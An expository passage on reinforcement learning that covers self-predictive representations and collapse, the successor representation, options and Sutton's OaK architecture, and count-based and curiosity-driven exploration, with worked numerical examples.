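In the cage where turning on the light earns 0.2, pressing the button at the food in the dark has a value of 1.1 and leads to a state with a value of 1. The formula gives the correct reward, 1.1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.2. Such a representation meets the strictest of the five conditions for merging states, preserving the whole reduced model, without a separate reward predictor.

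Ni and colleagues also describe a stricter kind of representation, which predicts reward and the next observation. If the encoder updates step by step, this representation can also predict what it will itself be at the next step. The reverse does not hold, so an agent can estimate values perfectly and still be unable to predict its next observation.

*DreamerNav* names DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 as the two leading approaches to world models. TD-MPC2 predicts its own representation and reconstructs nothing. On 20 simulated robot tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 when the agents received measurements of the robot's body and beat it when they received only images. The agents differ in many other ways, so DreamerV3's use of reconstruction may not explain its advantage on images.

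### Why a representation can collapse

If the encoder turns every situation into 0, the predictor can always output 0 and the self-prediction loss is zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this representational collapse. Learning values at the same time discourages collapse, because a constant representation can't distinguish good situations from bad ones, but it offers little protection until the agent has found some reward.

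The common remedy applies stop-gradient to the target. The copy *f̄* is either the current encoder, treated as fixed during the update, or a slowly moving average of past encoders. An encoder that always outputs 0 still has zero loss, but training is less likely to produce one.

Suppose the cleaning robot moves back and forth between the hallway and the kitchen. Its encoder represents the hallway as 2 and the kitchen as 1, and its predictor multiplies the current number by *p*. The best *p* is 0.8, which predicts 1.6 for the kitchen and 0.8 for the hallway. If the algorithm may also adjust the targets, it can always reduce the loss by shrinking both numbers, since halving them cuts the loss to a quarter. The table shows one small update from the same starting point.

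| | Hallway | Kitchen | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Targets adjustable | 1.83 | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| Targets fixed | 1.95 | 1.10 | 5.0 |

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that with fixed targets this sum stays constant if the steps are tiny and the predictor is always the best one for the current representation. The errors of a best-fitting predictor are uncorrelated with the representation, so the update changes the representation's direction without shrinking it.

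Although the sum stays constant, both numbers in the example approach 1.58 with more updates, and the encoder no longer distinguishes the hallway from the kitchen. The theorem is more useful when the encoder has several features, because the products between features also stay constant. Two features that start out independent therefore stay independent, so they cannot both become constant across rooms.

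In the same study's experiments, features began to collapse when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. The proof covers linear encoders and a fixed policy, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its policy. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) supports the role of stop-gradient with a simple model outside reinforcement learning, in which stop-gradient keeps different classes apart.

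### The successor representation

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, predicts where the agent will be. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, define it as

Ψ(s, s′) = 𝔼[ Σ γᵗ 1{Sₜ = s′} | S₀ = s ]

The sum runs over all time steps *t* from 0, and the term 1{Sₜ = s′} is 1 if the agent is in state *s′* at time *t* and 0 otherwise. Each entry is therefore the discounted number of times the agent will be in *s′* if it starts in *s* and follows its current policy.

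A robot that goes forward from the hallway and then docks is in the hallway now and in the kitchen one step later. With γ = 0.9, its entries are 1 for the hallway and 0.9 for the kitchen. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies these by the expected reward *r* for acting in each state:

V(s) = Σ Ψ(s, s′) r(s′)

This gives the hallway a value of 1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 10 = 8, the same as before. If the reward for docking rises to 20, the robot can compute the new value, −1 + 18 = 17, as soon as it learns the new reward. With ordinary Q-learning, it would have to update the kitchen estimate first and then the hallway estimate.

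The agent can learn Ψ from its transitions with a temporal-difference update in which visits take the place of reward:

Ψ(s, j) ← Ψ(s, j) + η[ 1{s = j} + γΨ(s′, j) − Ψ(s, j) ]

Here *s′* is the next state, η is the learning rate, and the agent makes the update for every state *j*. The resulting categories reflect travel time, so two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close on a map but have different successor representations if the way around is long. Machado and colleagues also use this structure to find options.

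In large worlds, the agent predicts future features instead of visits to individual states. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ(s), and ψ(s) is the expected discounted sum of future features, then the value of a state is V(s) = w·ψ(s). This fails if no weighted sum of the features equals the reward. Suppose a mouse has only the features "at the food" and "light on", and food yields a reward of 1 only when the light is on. Neither feature alone yields a reward, so both weights must be 0, but they must also add up to 1 because both features together do.

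The method also depends on the policy. If a reward of 50 appears in a bedroom behind the hallway, a robot that always goes forward predicts no visits to the bedroom, so the formula gives the same value as before, although the robot would do better to turn around. If someone blocks the way to the kitchen, the robot has to relearn its predictions even though no reward has changed.

### A television in the mouse's cage

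These methods treat distracting backgrounds very differently. Suppose a television stands behind the mouse's food, and the reward depends only on whether the mouse eats. The table shows whether each loss encourages the network to encode the television picture, and whether it encourages the network to encode the light that the mouse can turn on.

| What the network predicts | Random static | A repeating film | The light |
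|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | No | No | No |
| The current image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pixel changes under its control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its own next representation | No | Yes | Yes |

Self-prediction doesn't train a network to encode random static, because static doesn't help to predict anything later. But it can fill a representation with predictable, useless details, such as those of a film, where each frame helps to predict the next.

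The problem is worse when the network has little capacity. If the television screen flashes black and white across 1,000 pixels and the light covers 4, encoding the screen removes up to 250 times as much reconstruction error as encoding the light. A small network trained mainly on reconstruction could therefore learn to encode the screen instead of the light, even in a cage where food yields a reward only when the light is on.

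Results with reconstruction are mixed. It lowered A3C's final scores on Labyrinth, which has walls and floors that shimmer and pulse. Yet DreamerV3, which relies on reconstruction, outscored two strong agents on DMLab, a later version of the same platform. It did so with 100 million frames, a tenth of the data they had. It also beat specialized algorithms on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomized levels and visual distractions.

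Network size may explain part of the difference. DreamerV3 has 200 million adjustable weights by default, while the image network in Jaderberg and colleagues' agents ended in a layer of only 256 units. DreamerV3's loss also discourages it from encoding details that are hard to predict. Neither study changed only the background, so these results can't show how much the distraction reduced performance.

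Keeping only the features that matter for reward is better if the reward and the world never change. But if the light later starts to control the food door, a mouse that learned to predict images already has the feature it needs.

### How the learning objective changes what an agent ignores

Even without auxiliary predictions, two agents with the same reward can learn to ignore different things. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared DQN, which does Q-learning with a neural network, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. PPO also learns a value function, mainly to make its policy updates less noisy.

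The researchers looked for two ways of grouping states. One groups states that have the same best action, and the other groups states that are equivalent after relabeling the actions. In a 2 × 2 grid with the goal at the top right, for example, the agent should go up from the bottom right and right from the top left. Swapping "up" with "right" and "down" with "left" turns one situation into the other. This kind of simplification is formally called an MDP homomorphism.

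The DQN and PPO agents both learned to solve a maze with six two-way choices on the route to the goal. They saw the maze from above, and their networks were identical except for the output layers. Halvagal and colleagues compared each network's activations across pairs of states. In DQN, equivalent states had similar activations, while states that shared only a best action did not. PPO showed the opposite pattern.

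The two groupings overlap little. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% are equivalent and 30% share a best action. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are also equivalent, so PPO's pattern can't be a side effect of the other grouping.

DQN also reuses old experience, whereas PPO learns from its current policy. To separate this difference from the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a deep version of Sarsa, which learns values like DQN but from its current policy like PPO. In a smaller maze, it grouped states as DQN did, which suggests that the grouping came from learning values rather than a policy.

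It is less clear that DQN recognizes symmetry itself, because equivalent states also have the same value. Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze a good encoding of value coincides with the symmetries. In Pong, they compared game screens with their mirror images, and DQN's representations of the two were only slightly more similar than those of random pairs.

They also tested whether training on one Atari game helped with another. The table shows average scores early in training on the second game.

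| Second game | First game | DQN: no first game | DQN: after first game | PPO: no first game | PPO: after first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
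| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

DQN usually gained a little and PPO usually lost. But each result averages only three runs, and several differences are smaller than the variation between runs. When the agents trained much longer on the first game, the benefit mostly disappeared. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. They propose testing whether the link is causal by training PPO to group equivalent states.

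### Predictions that no designer chose

In all of these methods, a person decides what the agent should predict. In work by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), described in *Nature* and on their project page, *disco rl*, an automated search determines this instead. Their agents output a policy and extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, receives the agent's outputs and rewards and produces the loss that trains both the policy and the predictions.

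The search has two levels. Many agents learn in different environments using the same meta-network, which starts out random. The researchers then use the agents' performance to calculate how to change the meta-network so that agents trained with it would do better. Over many rounds, the meta-network becomes a learning rule, and the extra predictions take on whatever meaning helps agents get reward. The search for good reward functions in the boxes experiment also had two levels, but here the rewards stay fixed and the search changes how agents learn from them.

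In an earlier version, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) found such a rule using only toy environments, and it also worked on Atari games. The rule had developed its own form of bootstrapping, using later predictions to correct earlier ones, as Q-learning does.

The 2025 team used 57 Atari games to find one rule, Disco57. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a third-party summary, Disco57 scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier human-designed rules. This score is an average over the middle half of the results, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. Since the search used the same games, the score does not show how well the rule works on new problems.

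The better test is on environments that were not used in the search, where new agents must learn each task but the rule that trains them stays the same. Disco57 performed well on ProcGen, Crafter (a survival game) and NetHack (a dungeon game). A second rule, Disco103, came from a search that also included ProcGen and DMLab, and it was stronger. Oh and colleagues report that performance improved with more experience and with more numerous, varied and complex environments.

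An analysis showed that the extra predictions contained information about events in the near future, including large rewards and the future entropy of the agent's policy. This entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it strongly favors one. So the agent was partly predicting a property of its own future policy, which is neither a reward nor a feature of the outside world.

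## Turning learned features into subtasks and skills

A mouse that has learned to notice the light can then learn to turn it on by making the feature "light on" the goal of a subtask, a smaller problem with its own rule for success. The solution is an option, which the mouse can reuse whenever it needs the light.

### How an option becomes a single choice

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options in 1999. An option works like a subroutine that chooses each step according to the agent's current situation. For example, a robot following the option "go to the kitchen" can go around a chair left in the way. Options can also call other options, as when "make coffee" includes "fill the kettle".

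To compare an option with other choices, the agent needs a prediction of what the option leads to. An option model provides two quantities:

r(s, o) = 𝔼[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r_K ]

p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵏ Pr(option *o* stops in *s′* after *k* steps)

The first is the expected reward along the way, where *K* is the number of steps until the option stops. The second is the chance of ending in each state, discounted by the time it takes to get there. With these, a planner can update the value of a state in one calculation, however long the option lasts:

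V(s) ← max over *o* of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

Ordinary actions fit the same formula because they are options that always stop after one step.

Suppose the cleaning robot is in a study three steps from the kitchen, each step gives a reward of −1, and γ = 0.9. The reward part of "go to the kitchen" is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the entry for the kitchen is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the kitchen is worth 10, the option is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. If the kitchen's value later rises to 20, one update raises the study's value to 11.87. A planner with only one-step actions would need three updates, starting with the place nearest the kitchen.

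Each option also adds a calculation to every update, so an option that the planner never selects only slows it down.

### Learning skills in a playroom

In the 2004 work that placed the critic inside the organism, Singh and colleagues also built an agent that creates its own options. The agent acts in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turn music on and off. It has an eye, a hand and a marker. It can press or kick an object only when both its eye and hand are on that object, and a kicked ball rolls to the marker.

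The agent treats changes in light or sound as salient events. The first time the light comes on, for example, the following process begins:

1. The agent creates an option for turning on the light. The option stops when the light comes on.
2. The state just before the event becomes the option's first starting state. The agent later adds states that lead to a starting state, so it can begin the skill from further and further away.
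3. The agent improves the option's policy and model as it moves around the room, even while it is doing something else. If it happens to take a step that the option would also have taken, it can learn about the option from the result.
4. Whenever the light comes on again, the critic gives an intrinsic reward that depends on how badly the option's model predicted the event.

The formula for this reward is

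r = τ[1 − P(s′ | s)]

where *P* is the model's discounted probability of reaching the new state *s′* from the previous state *s*, and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, the first occurrence brings a reward of 1 if the model gave it no chance at all. When *P* has risen to 0.6, the reward is 0.4. With γ = 0.99, *P* can rise to 0.99 for an event one step away, so the reward ends up close to zero.

The agent adds the intrinsic reward only to the values it uses to decide what to do next. The option uses separate values, without the intrinsic reward, to determine how to turn on the light. The intrinsic reward therefore affects which skill the agent practices, and the skill remains after the reward has faded.

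As practice makes the option's model more accurate, the reward fades and the agent becomes "bored" with the event. If the light then comes on in a new situation, the model predicts it badly and the reward briefly returns.

The agent learned the simplest skills first. It turned the light on and off many times before it moved on to the music and then the monkey. It also kept using the switch after the reward had faded, because it needed the light to bring about other events. Once it had the simpler skills, it learned the more complex ones in few rewarded attempts.

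### Fourteen actions to make a monkey cry out

The toy monkey makes frightened sounds only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. The agent can see the colors of the blocks only when the light is on, so it has to turn on the light to find the blue block that starts the music, and then turn the light off again. Getting the monkey to make the sounds takes 14 elementary actions but only four skills.

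| Skill | Elementary actions |
|---|---|
| Turn on the light | Look at the switch, move the hand there, press |
| Turn on the music | Look at the blue block, move the hand there, press |
| Turn off the light | Look at the switch, move the hand there, press |
| Ring the bell | Look at the bell, move the marker there, look at the ball, move the hand there, kick |

Singh and colleagues compared two agents that received an extrinsic reward only when the monkey cried out. One also received intrinsic rewards for salient events. Averaged over 100 repetitions, that agent learned the task much more easily.

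The intrinsic reward both made this agent spend more time with the relevant objects and helped it build skills, so the comparison does not show how much each effect contributed. The task also suited the method unusually well, because all four steps in the table end in a change of light or sound.

The agent learned its skills and the order in which to practice them, but the skills were based on these events, which the researchers had chosen by hand. They intended the events to be useful in many environments, but an agent with this list would never create an option for opening a silent drawer, even if the drawer held something it would need later. It could learn to open the drawer only by ordinary Q-learning, after opening it had led to a reward.

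### Four ways to find subgoals

An early way to let an agent find its own subgoals was to look for bottleneck states, such as a doorway between two rooms. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto searched for states that appeared often on successful routes and rarely on unsuccessful ones. A skill for reaching a doorway is useful for many tasks because the agent must go through the same door whether its goal is the window or the sofa in the next room. But the usual skill takes the shortest route to the door, even if the agent loses reward along the way. Some environments, such as an open field, also have no bottlenecks.

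Eigenoptions, which Marlos Machado and colleagues introduced in 2017, are skills derived from the successor representation, the agent's predictions of which states it will visit. Each eigenvector of this representation assigns a number to every state, and in some eigenvectors the numbers change gradually across the environment. In a corridor of five squares, they might be −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. The subtask's reward is the change in this number at each step, so the agent gets 1 for every step to the right and stops at the end. An agent can learn these skills before it has found any reward, and they take it to distant places. However, the subtask's reward doesn't depend on whether those places are worth visiting or how much reward the agent loses on the way.

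The option-critic architecture (Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup, 2017) learns options without subgoals. It starts with random options and trains their policies and stopping conditions directly to increase the reward on the main task. That objective doesn't require the options to differ from one another or to be useful later. If one option can solve the whole task, the others may have little to contribute. The method also has nothing to learn from until the agent has found some reward.

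Metalearning uses one learning process to improve another, as in the search for the learning rule Disco57. In 2021 Vivek Veeriah and colleagues applied it to subgoals. Their agent has a manager that chooses among options and elementary actions. An outer learning process adjusts the rewards and stopping conditions that define the options, to make the options more useful to the manager across many tasks. A new manager then learned new tasks faster with these options. But people have to supply a collection of related training tasks and their rewards.

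### Subtasks that keep the original reward

A skill is most useful for planning if it collects reward along the way and ends somewhere valuable. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed subtasks that keep the original reward and add a bonus for stopping in a state with a chosen feature.

Their method estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, v(s) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(s). The option for feature *i* maximizes

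𝔼[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r_K + γᴷ⁻¹zᵢ(S_K) ]

where S_K is the state in which the option stops, and the value of stopping there is

zᵢ(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

Here *wᵢ* is the feature's current weight and *w̄ᵢ* is one of the highest values that this weight takes over time. The second term is the bonus, which is zero in any state without the feature. The option stops when *zᵢ(s)* is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

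For example, having an umbrella might be worth 5 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. On a dry day, the subtask adds a bonus of 5 for ending with an umbrella, so the agent can practice fetching one and learn how long it takes. When it next rains, the planner already has the skill. If an umbrella were always worth 5, the bonus would be zero and the subtask would be almost the same as the main task. The method is therefore useful only for features whose weights vary.

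Sutton and colleagues show that many kinds of subtask differ only in their reward for each step and their value for stopping.

| Type of option | Reward for each step | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | −1 | 0 at the subgoal; the option can't stop elsewhere |
| Eigenoption | Change in the pattern's number | 0 |
| Playroom option | The extrinsic reward | A value for reaching the salient event |
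| Reward-respecting option | The original reward | The state's estimated value plus the bonus |

The playroom options already included extrinsic reward, although only the monkey task provided any. Stopping now also depends on how good the final state is for the main task.

The size of the bonus matters. The first test world has two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step in a gray area between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1, all other steps give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The best route to the hallway avoids the gray area and takes 12 steps, so with a stopping value of 1 its discounted value is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895.

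Suppose a shortcut takes eight steps, three of them through the gray area, for a discounted penalty of about 2.9, while the detour takes twelve steps. With a stopping value of 1, arriving four steps earlier gains only 0.99⁷ − 0.99¹¹, or about 0.04, so the detour is better. With a stopping value of 100, the gain is about 3.7, so the shortcut is better. In the experiment, the option likewise took the detour with a bonus weight of 1 and the shortest path with a weight of 100.

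### Planning with different kinds of options

In the two-room world, Sutton and colleagues gave a planner models of the four possible moves and, in some runs, one option for reaching the hallway. Compared with using the moves alone, planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option but slower with the shortest-path option.

This follows from the planning formula, in which an option changes the plan only if it gives the highest total for some state. If the shortest path to the hallway reduces the total by about 2.9 and nothing in this world is worth more than 1, the option cannot give the highest total from the start state, but the planner still has to evaluate it in every update.

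A second test used four rooms connected by four hallways, with another area of negative reward. Each move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. Planning was fastest with four reward-respecting options, followed by four shortest-path options, then four eigenoptions, then a set of options from the option-critic.

Planning with the moves alone started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions but soon overtook it, and it finished slightly ahead of every other method. The final difference may not mean much, because the measure of progress was the planner's own estimate of the start state's value, which for many methods slightly exceeded the highest possible value.

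The poor result for the option-critic is surprising because it learns only from the original reward. Its policies reliably reached the goal, but its values were accurate only for the states it usually visited, while the planner updated states throughout the environment. Some of its options also looked like random movement in most places. The test therefore shows that these options worked poorly with this planner, but not that the option-critic learns bad behavior.

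The speed comparison also leaves out the experience needed to acquire the options. In the two-room world, the agent moved at random for 50,000 steps to learn the models, although planning was already close to its best after about 20,000. The world has only 72 squares, so Q-learning could probably have solved the task with that much experience. Learning the options and their models makes more sense for an agent that will plan many times, for example because the goal keeps moving while the penalized area stays in place.

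The researchers also chose the hallway features themselves. They describe feature-based subtasks as their most novel and least proven idea, and acknowledge that these subtasks turn the problem of finding options into one of choosing features.

### Skills before the first reward

Keeping the original reward gives little guidance to an agent that has not yet found any reward. The bonus depends on the highest past value of each weight, and all of these are still zero, so there is no bonus. Because the researchers had set the bonus weight to 1 in the two-room test, the agent could learn its options while its estimates for the main task were still zero.

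*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes Wayfarer, a system that computes rewards for its options from a learned representation that does not depend on the game's reward. Wayfarer can therefore train its options before it gets useful rewards from the game. A main network later learns from the game's reward how much each option is worth, and its choices affect what experience the options learn from next.

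The drawback is that a skill may pass through an area with penalties, since its own reward doesn't discourage this. The main network can avoid choosing such a skill, but it can't make the skill reach the same result by a better route. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* also mentions a possible compromise called the default representation, which resembles the successor representation but takes rewards into account. Options based on it can respond to penalties along the way, although the agent must again have encountered those penalties first.

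An agent could use both kinds of subtask at different times. It could explore with skills that ignore reward, then improve those skills for planning once it knows how its actions affect reward.

### The OaK loop

Sutton's proposal for an agent that chooses its own features is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton's summary of a talk, describes a five-step process that runs continually. For a mouse, it might work like this:

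1. **Construct a feature.** The mouse's network combines signals it already has into a new feature, such as "the food door is open".
2. **Pose a subtask.** The mouse sets itself the problem of making this feature high while collecting as much of its usual reward as possible.
3. **Learn an option.** Through practice, it learns to press the button that opens the door.
4. **Learn a model of the option.** It learns that opening the door takes about six steps and usually succeeds.
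5. **Plan with the model.** When it is hungry, it can consider opening the door as a single choice.

The agent should then use the results of planning to decide which features to keep. If the planner often uses the door option, the feature has proved useful, and the network can combine it with others to form new features. If the planner never uses the option, the agent can drop it and try another. The process could repeat at higher levels, with new skills built from earlier ones.

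The reward rule stays the same throughout. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Richard Sutton compared the process to a baby trying to make a toy repeat a sound (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). He argued that designers cannot list all such problems in advance, so the agent has to create them.

Sutton wants the models to cover large choices as well as small ones. In a talk in Shanghai in July 2026, he gave the example of whether someone would be happy after taking a job (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). A model that predicts one movement at a time would need an impossibly long chain of predictions to reach that outcome. An option model could in principle predict it in one step, if the agent had suitable features for "taking the job" and "being happy".

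An agent that turned every feature into a subtask would soon need too much memory and computation. In the linear models that Sutton and colleagues used, predicting what one option does to *d* features takes a *d* × *d* table of weights. With 1,000 features and one option for each, the models would need a billion weights, and the planner would have 1,000 extra options to evaluate in every update. So the agent has to choose which features to turn into subtasks before it has learned the skills that would show how useful those features are.

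The features also have to stay stable enough to support skills. If new experience shifted a feature's meaning from "the door is open" to "the light is on", the option built on that feature would aim at the wrong thing, and its model would predict results that no longer occur. OaK's planned solution is to give each weight its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts as it learns. Weights that encode established knowledge could then change slowly while others adapt quickly.

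### Which parts of OaK researchers have tested

In their 2022 experiments, Sutton and colleagues tested posing subtasks, learning options, learning models and planning. They ran these steps one after another in small grid worlds, where each square had its own feature. They did not test feature construction, the feedback from planning to features, or running all the steps at once.

In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, published an algorithm called continual backpropagation in *Nature*. Ordinary networks gradually lost their ability to learn when trained on one task after another. Networks kept learning when the algorithm regularly replaced a few little-used units with new random ones. The new units give an agent a steady supply of possible features, but the study did not test whether these make good subtasks.

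In the MIT lecture, Sutton said the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he could not show large-scale examples of OaK, according to The Tech. In Shanghai two months later, he said the loop was complete in theory but he could not build it yet. He also said general AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

Sutton had just founded a company to work on it. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported the launch of Oak Lab in July, with the long-term aim of an agent that runs on 20 watts of power. His co-founder is his former student Khurram Javed. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* adds that the lab wants its algorithms to learn in real time without storing or replaying data, which would rule out the replay of old experience that DQN relies on.

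The founders explain their plans at length in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton says that forgetting old knowledge is "totally curable" with separate learning rates and a continual supply of new units. He says the lab hopes to achieve this in the next couple of years, but it still has to combine these methods, so his claim is a prediction.

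Sutton also says in the interview that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it. MuZero is a clear counterexample, since it learns its model and searches with it. Javed immediately narrows the claim to models based on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself. The playroom agent planned with models of skills it had learned, but it does not contradict this narrower claim because researchers chose the events that defined those skills. MuZero learns its own representation, but its model predicts the result of one move at a time. A convincing test of OaK would need an agent that finds its own features, turns them into multi-step skills and plans better as a result.

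## Curiosity and other rewards computed from the agent's own knowledge

The playroom agent explored because its critic rewarded surprising events. Many later agents receive a similar reward from a fixed formula computed from their own counts, predictions or models. The reward depends on how the agent represents the world, so two agents with the same formula can seek different things.

### Two agents in one room

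The simplest reward of this kind depends on how often the agent has been in a state before:

r = 1/√n(φ(s))

Here *n* is the number of visits to the category φ(s), including the current one. The uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the square root makes the bonus roughly match how unsure the agent still is about what a state leads to.

Suppose a room has 100 wall panels, each with a different pattern. One agent has a separate category for every pattern, and another puts them all in the category "wall". Both look at one panel per step, going around the room in order. The table shows each agent's bonus for its latest look.

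| Looks so far | Agent with 100 patterns | Agent with "wall" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If both agents leave as soon as another look would bring less than 0.2, the first leaves after 2,500 looks and the second after 25. The two agents have the same reward rule and differ only in their categories, though an observer might conclude that the first has a special reward for patterns.

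Grouping the patterns saves time if they don't matter. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) studies an algorithm that adds a count bonus to its estimated rewards. The paper bounds how long the algorithm can behave clearly worse than it should. This bound grows with the square of the number of categories, so merging 100 categories into one lowers it by a factor of 10,000. But merging may also make the agent settle for a worse policy. If one pattern marks a hidden door, an agent that sees only "wall" has no reason to examine it.

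### Counting screens that rarely repeat

In a video game, almost every screen differs from earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so an agent that counts exact screens gets nearly the full bonus at every step. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) grouped screens by a short code. To get each bit of the code, they multiplied the pixels by random weights, added up the results and kept only the sign, using different weights for each bit. Similar screens tend to get the same code. The table shows average scores in two Atari games for codes of different lengths.

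| Game | No bonus | 16 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits | 256 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 3,326 | 4,029 | 3,932 | 4,683 | 1,117 |
| Venture | 121 | 0 | 218 | 142 | 263 | 306 |

In Frostbite, the 512-bit code picked up trivial details of the image, so nearly every screen counted as new and the agent scored lower than one with no bonus. The same code length gave the best result in Venture, so no single level of detail suits every game.

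Tang and colleagues also chose categories by hand for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer searches a temple full of traps. The agent averaged 1,672 points when the categories included enemy positions and 5,661 when they didn't. With enemy positions included, it kept watching enemies move from a distance, because each new arrangement earned a bonus. When the categories left out enemy positions, the agent's policy still received them, so the agent could dodge enemies. An agent can therefore use one representation to choose actions and a coarser one to decide what is new.

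Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced explicit categories with a density model, which learns how probable each screen is. Suppose the model gives a screen probability ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterward. If these were ordinary frequencies, they would equal N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where *N* is the number of times the screen had appeared among *n* screens. Solving for *N* gives a "pseudo-count":

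N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If it rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model had already learned the screen well. A screen the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) used neural networks as the density model, which determines which screens count as alike. Ali Taïga and colleagues show that pseudo-counts that are too low only waste time, but ones that are too high can end exploration before the agent has learned enough.

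### Rewards for prediction errors

Another family rewards the agent for observations that its world model predicts badly:

r = ‖ f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′) ‖²

The model *f* predicts the features of the next observation *x′* from the action *a* and the features φ(x) of the current observation. Like the playroom agent's reward, this reward fades as the model improves.

The features determine which prediction errors contribute to the reward. With raw pixels, a flickering background can produce more error than a door opening. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) instead trained the features by having a network infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. To tell "left" from "right", the network needs to encode the agent's position, but it does not need to encode clouds drifting by.

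In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving the agents any game score to learn from. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because an agent can use that signal alone to learn to survive. They compared raw pixels, features from a network trained to reconstruct images, features trained to infer actions, and features from an untrained random network.

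Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with action-inferring features and in 70% with random features. Random features probably did well because they never change, so the model has a fixed target to learn. But they transferred less well. Practicing on a daytime level of Super Mario Bros. helped agents on a night level only if they had the action-inferring features.

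Curiosity-driven agents learned to play some games competently because scoring points often leads to something new. In Breakout, each broken brick gives points and creates a less familiar pattern of bricks. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent can already predict, so the agent learned to stay alive. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game emulator broke down.

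In a few games, the curious agents did no better than random play, which is a weak baseline. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents succeeded in other games partly because game designers place new sights where they want players to go. Curiosity may be less useful in settings that weren't designed this way, such as a field or an office.

Curiosity also helped agents in a nine-room maze where the task gave a reward only at the goal. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, but curious agents typically learned to reach it every time.

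### The noisy television problem

Some events stay unpredictable however much an agent learns. If a television switches at random among 32 equally likely channels, even a perfect model gives the next picture a probability p of 1/32. A reward of −log₂ p then stays at 5 for every switch. A curious agent could stay in front of the screen and never explore the rest of the house.

Burda and colleagues created this situation in their maze by adding a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Agents learned much more slowly with either random or action-inferring features, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

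Features limited to what the agent can control should ignore a television that changes by itself, but they failed here because the agent could change the picture by pressing a button. A changed picture helps the network infer that the agent pressed the button, but the agent still cannot predict which picture will appear. Such features can also leave out things that matter. If a mouse cannot affect the light that controls its food door, features trained to infer the mouse's actions may not encode the light.

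Another remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error after new experience:

r = e(before) − e(after)

Suppose the agent's error in predicting a new machine falls from 0.8 to 0.5, then to 0.3 and 0.2. The reward is the drop in error at each step, so the agent receives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Once the agent knows the odds for each channel on the television, its error in predicting the television stays the same and the reward is zero.

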